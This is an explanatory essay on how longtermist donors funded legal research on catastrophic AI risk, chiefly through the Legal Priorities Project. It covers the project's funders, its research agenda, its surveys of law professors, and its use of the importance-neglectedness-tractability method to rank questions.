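# How Legal Scholarship Entered AI Safety Through Longtermist-Funded Research Organizations

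## Background: how legal research is funded, and what longtermist donors wanted from it

Legal researchers who work on catastrophic AI risk study how law could prevent or respond to very large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They ask who should pay when an AI system causes mass harm, which developers a safety statute should cover, how far the US Constitution's protection of speech limits such a statute, and whether AI agents should have a duty to obey the law. Since about 2018, a small group of lawyers and law students has done much of this work outside ordinary law faculties, at the Legal Priorities Project and its successor, the Institute for Law and AI. Most of their funding came from donors concerned with the long-term future of humanity.

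Longtermist-funded legal research is legal research that longtermist donors wholly or largely pay for. The term refers only to funding, since a tort scholar can take a grant from a longtermist foundation without sharing its philosophy. Many people who write on the same questions earn an ordinary university salary.

### How legal scholarship is made and paid for

In the United States, full-time law professors produce most legal scholarship. Law schools pay their salaries, often add a stipend for summer research, and let them choose their topics. The work requires databases and perhaps a student assistant, but no laboratory, so outside grants are much rarer than in the sciences. Even Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024), which drew on three years of observing and interviewing lawyers who work on existential risk, was funded by a research professorship at his own university.

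Legal scholarship is also published differently from work in other disciplines. Students edit most American law reviews, choosing among manuscripts that professors send to many journals at once, and peer review is uncommon. A tenured professor can therefore spend years on an unfashionable question, provided that some student editors like the articles. Hiring committees, prestige and current court cases influence which questions professors choose, but nobody asks professors to show that their questions matter more than the alternatives.

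British academics also choose their own topics, but every five to seven years panels of academics score each university's research in a government assessment, now called the Research Excellence Framework. The scores help determine how public research money is distributed. Conaghan, who chaired the law panel for the 2021 round, describes the exercise in *Legal research and the public good* (2023). Publications made up 60 per cent of the score in 2021, down from 70 per cent in 2008. Since 2014 the panels have also given credit for "impact", meaning effects outside the university, such as a change in how courts apply a rule. Conaghan credits the early exercises with making promotion depend more on research and less on fitting in. She also thinks the framework, along with other outside pressures, has probably eroded researchers' independence.

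In continental Europe, the traditional idea of a legal scholar's job was narrower. Bartl, Cebulak and Lawrence (2022), in *Introduction to The Politics of European Legal Research*, describe it as ordering legal materials, closing gaps and making a system of rules more coherent. They consider this approach still dominant in many EU countries. Scholars in that tradition take their questions largely from existing statutes and judgments. The tradition is now under strain, partly because researchers have to compete for scarcer funding, and Bartl and colleagues argue that disputes over method are also disputes over whose problems deserve study. A donor with a cause settles part of that dispute by choosing the problem before the lawyers get involved.

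### The ideas behind the money

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and work do the most good. Its members might, for example, compare health charities by how much each spends to prevent one death. Bliss reports that they commonly estimate this amount at two to five thousand dollars for the best programmes.

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future, including people not yet born, is a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist donor choosing between a programme against ordinary disease outbreaks and one against the rare outbreak that could kill everyone would give great weight to the fact that the second also protects every later generation. Many effective altruists are not longtermists and give to malaria prevention or animal welfare instead. Most of the lawyers Bliss interviewed doubted the strong version of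 longtermism, which holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today, and they consistently spoke of the danger to people now alive as well.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A laboratory-made virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Catastrophic risk is a wider category that covers any risk of very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic that killed fifty million people, whether or not humanity would recover. One definition that Bliss cites puts the threshold at ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss. The difference matters to lawyers because a legislature can act against a disaster of that size without taking any view on extinction.

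AI came to head the list of dangers largely because of estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, which Bliss summarises. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He gave AI that escapes human control or acts against human interests a one-in-ten chance of causing one, engineered pandemics one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change one in a thousand each. Ord called such numbers highly speculative, and William MacAskill, another philosopher central to longtermism, has suggested a total below one per cent. The figures are little better than guesses, but a donor who accepts only Ord's ranking, with AI well ahead of the rest, already has a reason to fund work on AI first.

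That work centres on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it stopped being one as developers produced better models.

### The donors

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest of the donors that recur in this history. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In announcing the new name, it said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The money has also gone to malaria vaccine trials, farm animal welfare and campaigns for more housing, so whether a particular grant is longtermist depends on what it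 was for.

Open Philanthropy's staff began to fund AI safety in 2015. Coefficient Giving explains the funding in economic terms. A company that advances AI capabilities is rewarded quickly, while the risks are uncertain, distant and mostly fall on other people. Competing companies will therefore spend too little on safety, and philanthropy can fill part of the gap. In describing its AI programme, *Navigating Transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving also raises the larger fear that misuse, loss of control or drastic social change could endanger civilization. The programme has made more than 570 grants for technical safety research, AI governance and policy, and training and recruiting people. Legal research fits most naturally under governance.

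The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A panel of "recommenders" studies the applications and advises Tallinn on who should get how much. The panel had twelve members in 2025, for a round that the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) valued at $34.92 million. The organizers planned to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. The fund's mission is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and its 2026 call for applications warned that AI could replace the human species entirely if humanity is careless. Under the same call, the fund supports an individual researcher only if an established organization agrees to act as sponsor. This rule matters for how legal work organized itself, because a lawyer with an idea but no university post needed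 to find an institution first.

The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a much smaller scale. It pooled donations and passed them on in small, early grants, often to individuals. EA Funds, which housed it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 totaling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. The managers' farewell post, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), describes a broadly longtermist remit that had narrowed in recent years to mostly AI risk. Few others made grants in AI safety when the managers started, but many did by the time they closed the fund in August 2026, and the managers had other projects they thought more valuable. EA Funds immediately opened a successor, which the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) describes as a fund for technical AI safety and AI governance.

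The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months and got its money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had pledged much of a fortune once worth $29 billion to reducing existential risk. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* (2022) reports that the fund opened in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and that its staff planned to give away at least $100 million and perhaps $1 billion. The lower figure is nearly three times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in its whole existence.

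FTX collapsed in early November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, Reynolds reported the next day in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), that they could no longer process grants and that many committed grants would probably go unpaid. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Bliss records a steep fall in funding over the following year, which he attributes to FTX and to the shrinking fortunes of other donors, although he thought the sums still committed to effective altruist causes probably exceeded $10 billion. Losing a large donor was serious for any young organization because the field had so few.

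Longtermist donors state their aims in terms of the future they want to secure, and legal scholarship is at most a means to it. This makes results hard to judge. Coefficient Giving contrasts its work on lead poisoning, where researchers can measure the lead in people's blood, with its work to make a global catastrophe less likely, where nobody can observe the quantity that matters. There, its staff rely instead on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking proposals against each other. An article on tort liability is an extreme case, because it makes nobody safer until a judge or legislator adopts its idea and a company changes its behavior as a result. Donors could more reasonably look for intermediate results, such as a workable draft rule, an official who takes the problem seriously, or a few more trained people. A British assessment panel also gives credit for effects outside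 the university, but publications still count for most of the score.

### Why law came late

In the 2000s and early 2010s, effective altruists worked mainly on global poverty and health, where they could compare programmes by cost and result. They later extended their concern to animals and future generations. The early focus shaped the advice that young lawyers got. GiveWell has estimated that certain health programmes in Guinea save a life for about $4,500. At that rate, a lawyer at a commercial firm who gave away $45,000 a year could expect to save ten lives annually, while no comparable estimate existed for lawsuits or law review articles.

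Some of the people Bliss interviewed remembered the resulting attitude. One said that until very recently, effective altruists had believed that "litigation is useless, law is useless". Law students who asked for career advice were told to take high-paying jobs and "earn to give", which meant donating a good part of their salary to effective charities. These recollections come from people who went into legal or political work on existential risk anyway. They show that the advice was given, but not how many students followed it.

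The sceptics had some good reasons for doubt. Scholars of law and social movements had warned for decades against a "myth of rights", the belief that a victory in court will by itself change how people live. Bliss observes that lawyers in effective altruism had been drawn to the opposite myth. His interviewees also named obstacles specific to their subject. Courts reason from precedent, and there is no precedent for human extinction. Judges seldom have training in probability, which is needed to follow the argument for acting on unlikely disasters. Legislators were no easier to reach. One interviewee who worked on policy guessed that 99.5 per cent of policymakers do not seriously believe humans could die out within a century, and another described elected officials with constituents "hounding them" every second of the day.

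Legal academics had shown little interest in the subject. The two most cited legal scholars in the United States had both written about disasters, Richard Posner in *Catastrophe* (2004) and Cass Sunstein in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and *Averting Catastrophe* (2021). But as Bliss points out, neither connected this work to the literature on existential risk that philosophers at Oxford had been building over the same years. Prominent professors could publish on catastrophe, but no group of legal researchers had the job of continuing their work.

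Effective altruists can be drawn to neglected fields because the first few people to work on a large problem may achieve more than another hundred would in a crowded field. For legal work, this holds only if law can make a difference to the problem. Bliss found that opinion had shifted within a few years, and by 2024 legal efforts were receiving a great deal of funding and support, though the old doubts about whether law could help remained. Even interviewees who wanted constitutions to recognise the rights of future generations repeatedly worried that no court would meaningfully enforce them.

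## The Legal Priorities Project, 2018 to 2022

In autumn 2018, members of Harvard Law School's effective altruism group had the idea for a research organization that would choose legal questions by how much the answers could matter to the world. It became the Legal Priorities Project, founded by Christoph Winter, Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett. Bliss describes the founders as students and a visiting professor.

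They raised their first money, registered a nonprofit, hosted a seminar at Harvard and ran a summer research fellowship before they announced the project in August 2020. At that point they hoped to set up a centre or institute at a leading American or British law school within two years. At the end of 2022 the project was still independent, and most of its staff worked remotely from several countries. A university might have given its researchers salaries that did not depend on donors, and more standing with other academics. Independence let the project hire without a faculty vote and drop a topic when another seemed more important.

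The founders called their approach legal priorities research, meaning that they would decide which legal questions matter most and then work on them. In a 2021 interview with the podcast Hear This Idea, Winter said that scholars could set priorities this way without being longtermists, as long as they were open about their assumptions. The aim was to find the biggest problems in the world and use law to solve them, rather than to find the biggest problems within law. A confused area of contract law might not qualify, even if it occupied many professors for years.

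### The first donors

The Legal Priorities Project's first two rounds of funding came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, on the advice of Effective Giving, an organization that advises wealthy donors. The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 grant list includes $135,000 for the project to hire staff for longtermist legal research and strengthen its operations.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund was another early supporter. In its round for the first half of 2021, six recommenders advised two funders, Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb. According to the fund's *SFF-2021-H1-process recommendations announcement*, each recommender estimated how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant, and how quickly that value would fall as the applicant received more. The organizers used these estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and the recommenders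 adjusted their estimates after discussion. Under this system, a group of lawyers has to persuade the panel that its next $50,000 would do more good than the same sum given to another applicant, who may work on something entirely different.

Open Philanthropy recommended grants to the project of $170,000 for general support, $75,000 for a summer fellowship in law and AI, and $34,000 for research on lawsuits in South Asia that could advance animal rights, pandemic prevention or AI safety. The FTX Future Fund also supported the project during the fund's brief existence.

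According to its 2022 annual report, the Legal Priorities Project applied for 14 grants between its beginnings in late 2019 and the end of 2022. It received ten in full and three in part, and was waiting to hear about one. The staff still spent much of their time raising money. Funds for a summer institute in September 2022 arrived only in late April, so they had to organize the event in a hurry. Two of the project's backers, Delo and Sam Bankman-Fried, had made their fortunes from cryptocurrency exchanges, so part of its income depended on a single volatile industry.

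### The research agenda of January 2021

A little over four months after the launch, the project published *Legal Priorities Research*, a long list of questions for legal scholars by Winter, Schuett and eight colleagues. In the first of its three parts, they explained their philosophical assumptions and method, and argued that legal scholars had neglected setting priorities. The second part covered four focus areas: AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and meta-research. They included synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, because of the danger of engineered pandemics. Meta-research meant questions about how to choose legal research, such as whether to concentrate on national or international law. In the last part they discussed space governance and animal law, which they thought promising but had not yet compared closely with the other areas.

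The focus areas were still unsettled. At the launch, the founders had listed extreme climate change but not meta-research. By January, climate change was no longer a focus area, although Daniel Bertram wrote a chapter on it for the agenda in 2022.

The US National Academies later reprinted the AI chapter in *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity* (2023), a briefing packet for a webinar. Winter and his co-authors wrote in the chapter that there was surprisingly little legal research on the long-term effects of AI. They cited eight exceptions, seven of which were written or co-written by O'Keefe or Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar whom the project hired in 2022.

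The chapter starts with accidents. It defines an AI accident as any unintended and harmful behavior of an AI system, and its greatest concern is a very capable system with goals that conflict with human values. It covers how a safety law should define the systems it applies to, whether governments need new regulators, and how anyone could check that developers comply. It also covers whether liability could do much about accidents that threaten human survival, and whether existing criminal law already punishes people who make such accidents more likely. The example given is section 221 of the German Criminal Code, which punishes leaving a person helpless and in danger of death or serious injury. Prosecutors apply it to the danger facing a particular victim, so only a bold court would extend it to a laboratory that endangers everyone.

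Misuse raises different legal problems because somebody intends the harm. The project considered terrorists gaining control of AI weapons, and a government using AI surveillance to suppress opposition forever. It also asked whether the law should restrict publishing dangerous scientific knowledge, and how far a constitution would allow that. Courts could be part of the danger too, because if AI systems replaced most judges, the values their designers built in might become very hard to change, even after society's values had changed.

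AI could cause harm without an accident or deliberate misuse. If it made a country's retaliatory nuclear weapons possible to find, enemies could hope to strike first and escape retaliation, which would weaken deterrence. Competition could also tempt AI developers to neglect safety. Winter and his co-authors asked about treaties, certification schemes and contracts that commit developers to act responsibly. They also asked when it would be better for governments not to know that someone was developing advanced AI. Few lawyers would ask that, because legal scholarship usually assumes that the state should know what it has to regulate. Winter and his co-authors started from the outcome they wanted and treated government as one more actor that might help or hinder it.

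The rest of the National Academies' reprint covers an even wider range of questions, including when artificial minds should have legal protection from suffering and whether competition law could restrain an AI monopoly. One proposal, the "Windfall Clause", is a voluntary but binding promise by an AI company to give away a large share of its profits if they become enormous by historical standards. O'Keefe had been lead author on the report that set it out.

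This chapter contains early versions of all four legal questions that the project's researchers and their allies later studied in detail, each in a sentence or two. Two of them concern liability for accidents and which systems a safety law should cover. A third, about restricting scientific knowledge, anticipates the later work on free speech. The fourth is how far the law itself could stand in for the values that an AI system ought to have, which is close to the idea behind law-following AI. The chapter mentions these questions without analyzing them, so a reader would learn that liability might matter but not what a plaintiff would have to prove.

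### Asking law professors about the far future

The agenda also suggested surveys as one way to find out what other legal researchers thought about the long-term future. Martínez and Winter carried out a broad one in 2021. As they explain in a post for Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, they questioned over 500 legal academics from leading universities around the English-speaking world. In a separate study, they questioned over 1,000 American adults who were not legal experts.

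For the main question, respondents rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how much the law currently protects each of several groups, and then how much it should. The groups included people alive today, future generations, animals, the environment and AI.

On average, the legal academics wanted people living 100 or more years from now to have about three times as much protection as they thought the law currently gave. Because the scale stopped at 100, their average rating of current protection cannot have been much above 33. More than two-thirds thought there was some legal basis for future people, even those living more than a century from now, to sue over harm done to them. They considered law one of the more predictable and feasible ways to help future generations, and environmental and constitutional law its most promising branches. They were moderately confident that law could help protect humanity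 from existential risks.

*The Rise of the Constitutional Protection of Future Generations* (Araujo and Koessler, 2021), another of the project's early papers, examined every written national constitution, past and present, and described future generations as a new holder of legal interests. Bliss puts the number of constitutions that now mention them at 81. If the professors were right to rate current protection low, these mentions had done little to protect future generations.

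The survey is good evidence that concern for future people was not eccentric among the academics who answered. Martínez and Winter found the same pattern across the main demographic groups. *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter 2023) later reported that experts and laypeople widely shared the view regardless of gender, culture or politics. This bears on whether a judge or a law review editor would dismiss the whole subject.

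The survey is weaker evidence about priorities. Respondents could ask for more protection for every group because the rating scale did not require any trade-offs. A professor who favored tripling the protection of people in the year 2150 might still oppose a tax, a ban or a delay in new technology that would achieve it. People who care about future generations may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them. Finally, a rating of 60 has no fixed legal meaning, so one respondent could have had a constitutional right in mind and another a government committee.

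Support for future generations also does not imply much concern about AI. Many respondents may have been thinking about the climate, where lawyers already bring cases on behalf of the young and the unborn. The Environmental Law Institute discussed the results as a guide to using law against climate change, and noted that people commonly associate environmental law with future generations. Harris, who summarized the survey for fellow longtermists, was interested in how law could safeguard people in the coming centuries and millennia, and the answers are consistent with both readings.

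The survey was also meant to attract people to the field. In its annual report for 2022, the Legal Priorities Project classed surveys of law professors as "field-building inspired research", meaning research chosen partly for that purpose. A professor who learns that hundreds of colleagues want the law to do more for future people has less reason to fear looking foolish by writing about the subject. This helps explain why the project asked these questions so early, though it does not make the answers false.

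### Building a field with six staff

The project spent about $1.1 million in 2022. Its core team averaged the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff, including 3.6 in research and 1.1 in events. That year, journals and book editors accepted seven of its papers, and Maas signed a contract with Oxford University Press for a book on AI governance.

The staff thought, from their own experience, that this was much more than a typical legal research group of their size produces, but they gave no figures for other groups. The total should also be read with caution. Two of the seven papers were chapters that Maas had mostly written before he joined, and another was Bliss's study of the project itself. Three were by Martínez and Winter, who mostly studied what people think the law owes to future generations. Only two papers were mainly about AI, one on AI systems that act as judges and the other on military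 AI. The project had not yet focused on questions about regulating AI developers, for which it later became known.

Donors could also look for effects on policy. The clearest example the staff offered was the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which were meant to gather states' existing international obligations, including some that bear on existential risk, in one document. The staff said their research had informed the principles but did not identify a passage that would have been different without it, so the size of the contribution is hard to judge.

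The Legal Priorities Project offered a one-week summer institute in Oxford for law and policy students and people early in their careers. For its 35 places, 473 people applied, including 200 from the twenty highest-ranked law schools in the world. The organizers wanted to reach people with little previous exposure to their ideas, who made up 85 per cent of applicants but only 40 per cent of those who attended. About 3 in 100 of these newcomers attended, against about 30 in 100 of the applicants who already knew something about longtermism. The second group may have written better applications, but the effect was to favor people who were already partly persuaded.

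Senior researchers were much harder to recruit. In early 2022 the project advertised three permanent posts and one visiting post, and 79 people applied, including 3 full professors, 7 associate professors and 28 assistant professors. The project made one offer, to Maas, who accepted. The staff called senior recruitment their main bottleneck and said that most applicants, though often highly qualified, were still very new to the project's priorities.

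The project partly caused this shortage. Experienced legal academics wanted the jobs, but the staff could not find candidates who combined experience with knowledge of longtermism or existential risk, and in 2022 very few legal scholars had both. A new field can get its first senior people by hiring experts on, say, product liability and waiting for them to learn about AI risk, or by training students who care about AI risk and waiting for them to become experts. The project mostly chose to train students. The team kept its shared aims but had few people who had spent years on a particular body of law.

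The project got around the problem by holding a writing competition. It invited papers on how cost-benefit analysis, the method American agencies use to weigh proposed rules, should account for catastrophic and existential risks. Outside judges read the entries without the authors' names and awarded prizes of between $2,500 and $30,000. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, one of the project's 2021 summer fellows, came first. Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, both established American law professors, took second prizes. For much less than a salary, the project got senior scholars to apply their expertise to its subject without leaving their universities.

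Some of the people the project trained left for other organizations. Schuett and Leonie Koessler moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and Renan Araújo went to Rethink Priorities, which does research for the effective altruism movement. Others set up programmes, including a fellowship in Nairobi. The project counted these moves as successes, which was reasonable given that it wanted to build a field. However, the moves were mostly to other nonprofits, and a field made up of nonprofits needs new grants every year, unlike one made up of tenured professors.

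Some former staff still helped run the project. All four founders were on its five-member board at the end of 2022. O'Keefe and the fifth director, Jade Leung, worked for OpenAI, a company that any law on advanced AI would have to cover. For 2023, the staff hoped to hire a senior researcher with a background in American law to work on AI, an early sign of the change in focus that would also lead to a new name.

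### A researcher among the researchers

Much of what outsiders know about the project's daily life comes from Bliss's study *Existential Advocacy*. Over five months in 2021 and 2022, Bliss observed 59 of the project's online meetings, including weekly staff meetings, small-group discussions and research workshops, and read internal documents. About twelve people usually took part in the full staff meetings. Over three years he also interviewed 53 people, including project staff, summer fellows and advocates from other organizations, and attended more than twenty conferences and workshops.

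Bliss used ethnography, in which a researcher joins a community and takes detailed notes on how its members behave. He looked for themes in his notes and built his account of the group's methods from them, rather than testing a hypothesis. His interviews began with how each person had become interested in existential risk, then covered their organizations' culture and their legal strategy. This approach suits studying how the lawyers made decisions and what they believed they were doing, but it cannot establish whether their methods worked better than those of other lawyers, because Bliss did not follow a comparison group. He kept most participants anonymous, which probably made them more candid but prevents other scholars from checking who said what.

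Bliss disclosed that he began as an outside observer but became an active participant who continued to attend the project's meetings and contributed to its strategy discussions. He generally agreed with its members that existential risk matters and that they were taking useful steps. He presented early findings to them several times and invited participants to comment on a draft. He acknowledged that his warm relations with them had probably influenced some of his interpretations, though he thought their habit of inviting criticism reduced the problem.

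That habit protects only partly against bias, because people can sincerely welcome criticism and still influence which criticisms occur to a friend. Bliss also had an institutional connection, as the Legal Priorities Project listed him as a senior research fellow on a one-year residency in 2022. His study is therefore most convincing where participants admit to doubts or mistakes, since neither he nor they had much reason to exaggerate those. His praise for how closely they followed their own ideals of open-minded reasoning needs support from someone who never joined.

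## Choosing legal questions by importance, neglectedness and tractability

The founders of the Legal Priorities Project wanted to work on the legal questions whose answers could matter most. To compare questions that have little in common, they borrowed a method from effective altruism called INT, which ranks problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. A problem ranks high if solving it would do a great deal of good, few people are working on it, and more work would probably make progress.

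Open Philanthropy created the framework, so the project and one of its donors compared problems in much the same way. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, then developed a numerical version with staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Its guide, *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, mostly concerns large problems such as malaria and factory farming. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, also from 80,000 Hours, recommends similar tests for comparing projects within a single field, which is closer to what a legal researcher has to do.

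### The formula

A researcher choosing a question would like to know how much good one more person could do by working on it. Since this is hard to estimate directly, 80,000 Hours splits it into three ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ added researcher

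Good done per added researcher = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good done per added researcher, because the intermediate terms cancel. "Share of the problem solved" is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, and "percentage increase in resources" is the denominator of tractability and the numerator of neglectedness.

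80,000 Hours used to score tractability by qualitative judgment, but now asks what share of the problem people would solve by doubling the resources going into it. It measures neglectedness as a percentage because one newcomer makes more difference to a group of five than to a group of 200. This assumes diminishing returns, since people tend to take the best opportunities first and latecomers achieve less.

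Suppose a young lawyer has to choose between two questions. One is how discrimination law should apply to software that screens job applicants, which many scholars already study. The other is who should pay if an AI system causes a catastrophe, which almost none study. The figures in this table are invented, and a "unit" is an arbitrary amount of good.

| Invented figures | Hiring discrimination | Catastrophic liability |
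|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 10 units | 20 units |
| Share solved by a 1% increase in researchers | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Researchers already at work | 200 | 5 |
| Increase from one more researcher | 0.5% | 20% |
| Good done by one more researcher | 1 unit | 8 units |

For hiring discrimination the product is 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, and for catastrophic liability it is 20 × 0.02 × 20 = 8. The lawyer would do eight times as much good working on liability, mainly because it is more neglected. Doubling the number of researchers would solve only 2 per cent of the liability problem, compared with 20 per cent of hiring discrimination.

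Suppose the lawyer has overestimated the importance of catastrophic liability tenfold, perhaps because a catastrophe is ten times less likely than it seemed. One more researcher would then do 0.8 units of good, and hiring discrimination would be the better choice. If the lawyer has instead underestimated the importance of catastrophic liability tenfold, one more researcher would do 80 units of good. Errors of this size are quite possible. For example, Ord's and MacAskill's figures for existential risk differ by a factor of more than sixteen.

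80,000 Hours allows for such errors when it compares problems. It uses a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much good. Its staff are reasonably confident in a ranking when the gap is four points, or a hundredfold, and treat a gap of three points or less as a close call. The eightfold lead in the example is worth only about 1.8 points, so by that standard the lawyer should not trust it much.

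### Applying INT to law

Bliss found that the Legal Priorities Project's lawyers started from cause neutrality, which means they were open to working on any problem until they had compared the alternatives. Lawyers who work for social change more often come to a cause through their identity, values or ideology, or because of available money and opportunities. The project's lawyers discussed moral principles first. They often spoke of maximizing well-being, but most hesitated to embrace utilitarianism fully, and some described themselves as two-thirds utilitarian.

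Cause neutrality requires people to abandon a favorite cause when the evidence changes. One participant told Bliss that anyone who proved that AI safety was not a big risk "would be celebrated". But it doesn't require people to be neutral about values. Someone who gives future generations little weight could apply INT perfectly and still choose to work on hiring discrimination.

The project changed its ranking over time. Early in Bliss's study, the team ranked engineered pandemics first because a pandemic could cause widespread illness and death in this generation and affect later ones, governments were paying little attention to the danger, and there was evidence that lawsuits could help against unsafe laboratory practices. The team considered existential threats from AI highly important and neglected, but less tractable. AI moved up when new opportunities for legal and political action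 appeared. The staff debated such changes at length, including at a three-day retreat that Bliss attended.

In its 2022 report, the Legal Priorities Project gave further reasons for the change. Its staff now expected very powerful AI sooner. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made policymakers and legal academics take the technology more seriously, and researchers increasingly agreed on which safety measures were worth pursuing. The staff also expected diminishing returns from more research on the general legal protection of future generations, partly because they thought their own work on it had succeeded.

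Public attention raises AI's priority under this method by making it more tractable, since officials are more willing to listen, but lowers it by making AI less neglected, since other researchers start working on it. The staff's report gives no scores, so outsiders cannot check how they weighed the two effects. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies on judgment about the direction of each change rather than on a calculation.

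### From an end goal to a day's work

INT helps choose a problem, but a lawyer still has to decide what to do about it. Bliss describes how the project's staff worked backwards from an end goal, asking at each stage what would have to happen first. Their internal map started from a world in which "humanity's long-term potential is safeguarded". They admitted this was far too vague to guide decisions, but used it to connect the steps below it. In one chain, policymakers would need to know and value research on existential risk. This would require the project to have relationships with policymakers and affiliates in policy careers, and before that, contacts at organizations already doing policy work.

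The staff took a similar approach to pandemics. According to the Legal Priorities Project, Laurens Prins interviewed biosecurity experts to identify the main risk factors, ten intermediate objectives that could reduce them, and the people or bodies that would have to act. Prins then surveyed experts from science, public health, law, policy and other fields about which of these deserved priority. This let specialists outside law narrow down where a legal rule might help.

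They also compared each plan with what would happen without it. When the United Nations was drafting a Declaration on Future Generations, the project's staff discussed at length whether to send formal comments, asking whether the comments would change anything and what else they could do with the same hours. An internal report on litigation likewise advised considering the chance that a legislature or government would take up an issue anyway. Winning a case can have little effect if parliament was about to change the law.

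Neglectedness was also a factor in the choice of legal methods. In the 2021 interview with Hear This Idea, Winter pointed out that others concerned with the long-term future were already focusing on legislators, which was a reason for the project to consider courts. Courts also protect people who lack political power, and future generations cannot vote. Winter stressed that this was still an open question.

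### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

In its 2022 report, the Legal Priorities Project proposed a way to judge laws as well as topics. Under the Most Important Case Hypothesis, most of a law's net effect on society may depend on how well it handles a few extremely important cases, rather than on how well it works on average. A "case" here means a scenario, which may never reach a court.

Suppose a liability rule costs businesses $10 million a year in ordinary disputes but reduces the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000. The expected saving is $100 million a year, ten times the cost, so an analyst could almost ignore the ordinary disputes. If the rule reduces the chance by only one in ten million, the expected saving falls to $1 million, and the cost of ordinary disputes outweighs it. The hypothesis simplifies the analysis by making nearly everything depend on one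 probability, but that probability is also the hardest number to estimate.

The staff hoped to estimate such numbers with forecasters' help. They also planned experiments in which real judges would decide the same cases under different laws, to see which laws worked best against catastrophic risks. Other studies would test how judges and the public understand terms such as "existential risk", since a statute may fail if a court reads its main term differently than its drafters did.

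They acknowledged that the hypothesis might fail, and expected to spend most of their research time on more traditional legal analysis. They also noted that the hypothesis assumed a longtermist form of cost-benefit analysis, without the discount rates governments traditionally use to value future benefits less than present ones. A further difficulty is that if a rule works badly in ordinary cases, legislators may repeal it before the catastrophe it was designed for.

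### How legal scholars usually choose

Mæhle (2017), in *Pursuing Legal Research*, describes how researchers who want to understand law better choose what to study. They look for originality, rigour and significance, among other qualities. A scholar might clarify a new rule, or find a connection between rules that others have missed. One of Mæhle's examples is whether human dignity has a collective dimension, which a scholar could investigate through UNESCO's declaration on bioethics and human rights. The result could be excellent scholarship even if no government or hospital acted on it. Mæhle explicitly leaves aside how useful research is to legal practice or lawmaking, which is much of what the Legal Priorities Project wanted to estimate.

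In Mæhle's account, scholars test an idea's promise by discussing it with colleagues, who can expose weak assumptions and suggest other approaches. These judgments are provisional, and several approaches can seem worth pursuing at once. Mæhle also warns that some lines of inquiry may crowd out others, causing scholars to miss chances for insight. The neglectedness criterion reflects a similar concern, but Mæhle relies on open discussion to correct the imbalance, while someone applying INT counts the people and money already committed.

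Lawyers who bring cases for a cause face different pressures. *Understanding the Litigation Priorities of Legal Impact Organizations* groups the possible influences on which cases they choose into community input, funding and resources, perceived opportunities, staff autonomy and boards of directors. A pending case or an angry community gives lawyers a question with real facts and a deadline, and affected people can tell them if they have misunderstood the problem. Advocates for future generations get no such correction from the people they represent, and one of the project's members told Bliss that these advocates had to rely on "internal accountability", meaning the integrity of their own moral reasoning.

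Career incentives also affect which questions scholars choose. Tran observes in *If Research Agenda Were Honest* that law schools often ask aspiring scholars for a research agenda. Candidates therefore need topics that a hiring committee will recognize as a coherent body of work. They also need journals to accept that work, and *Legal scholarship* (Reinstein and Dylan R., 2024) reports an assistant professor's account of the process. American law reviews have two main submission periods a year, in February and August, and an author can send a paper to between 50 and 100 journals at once. An author who gets an offer from one journal uses it to seek an offer from a higher-ranked one. The student editors may read only the abstract and perhaps the introduction before deciding whether to read on, which gives authors a reason to choose topics whose significance a busy student can grasp in a page.

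Another law professor told Reinstein that legal scholarship is split between analyzing cases and analyzing theory, with too little practical work in between. If so, useful questions could go unanswered because neither group of scholars sees them as its job.

### Objections to INT

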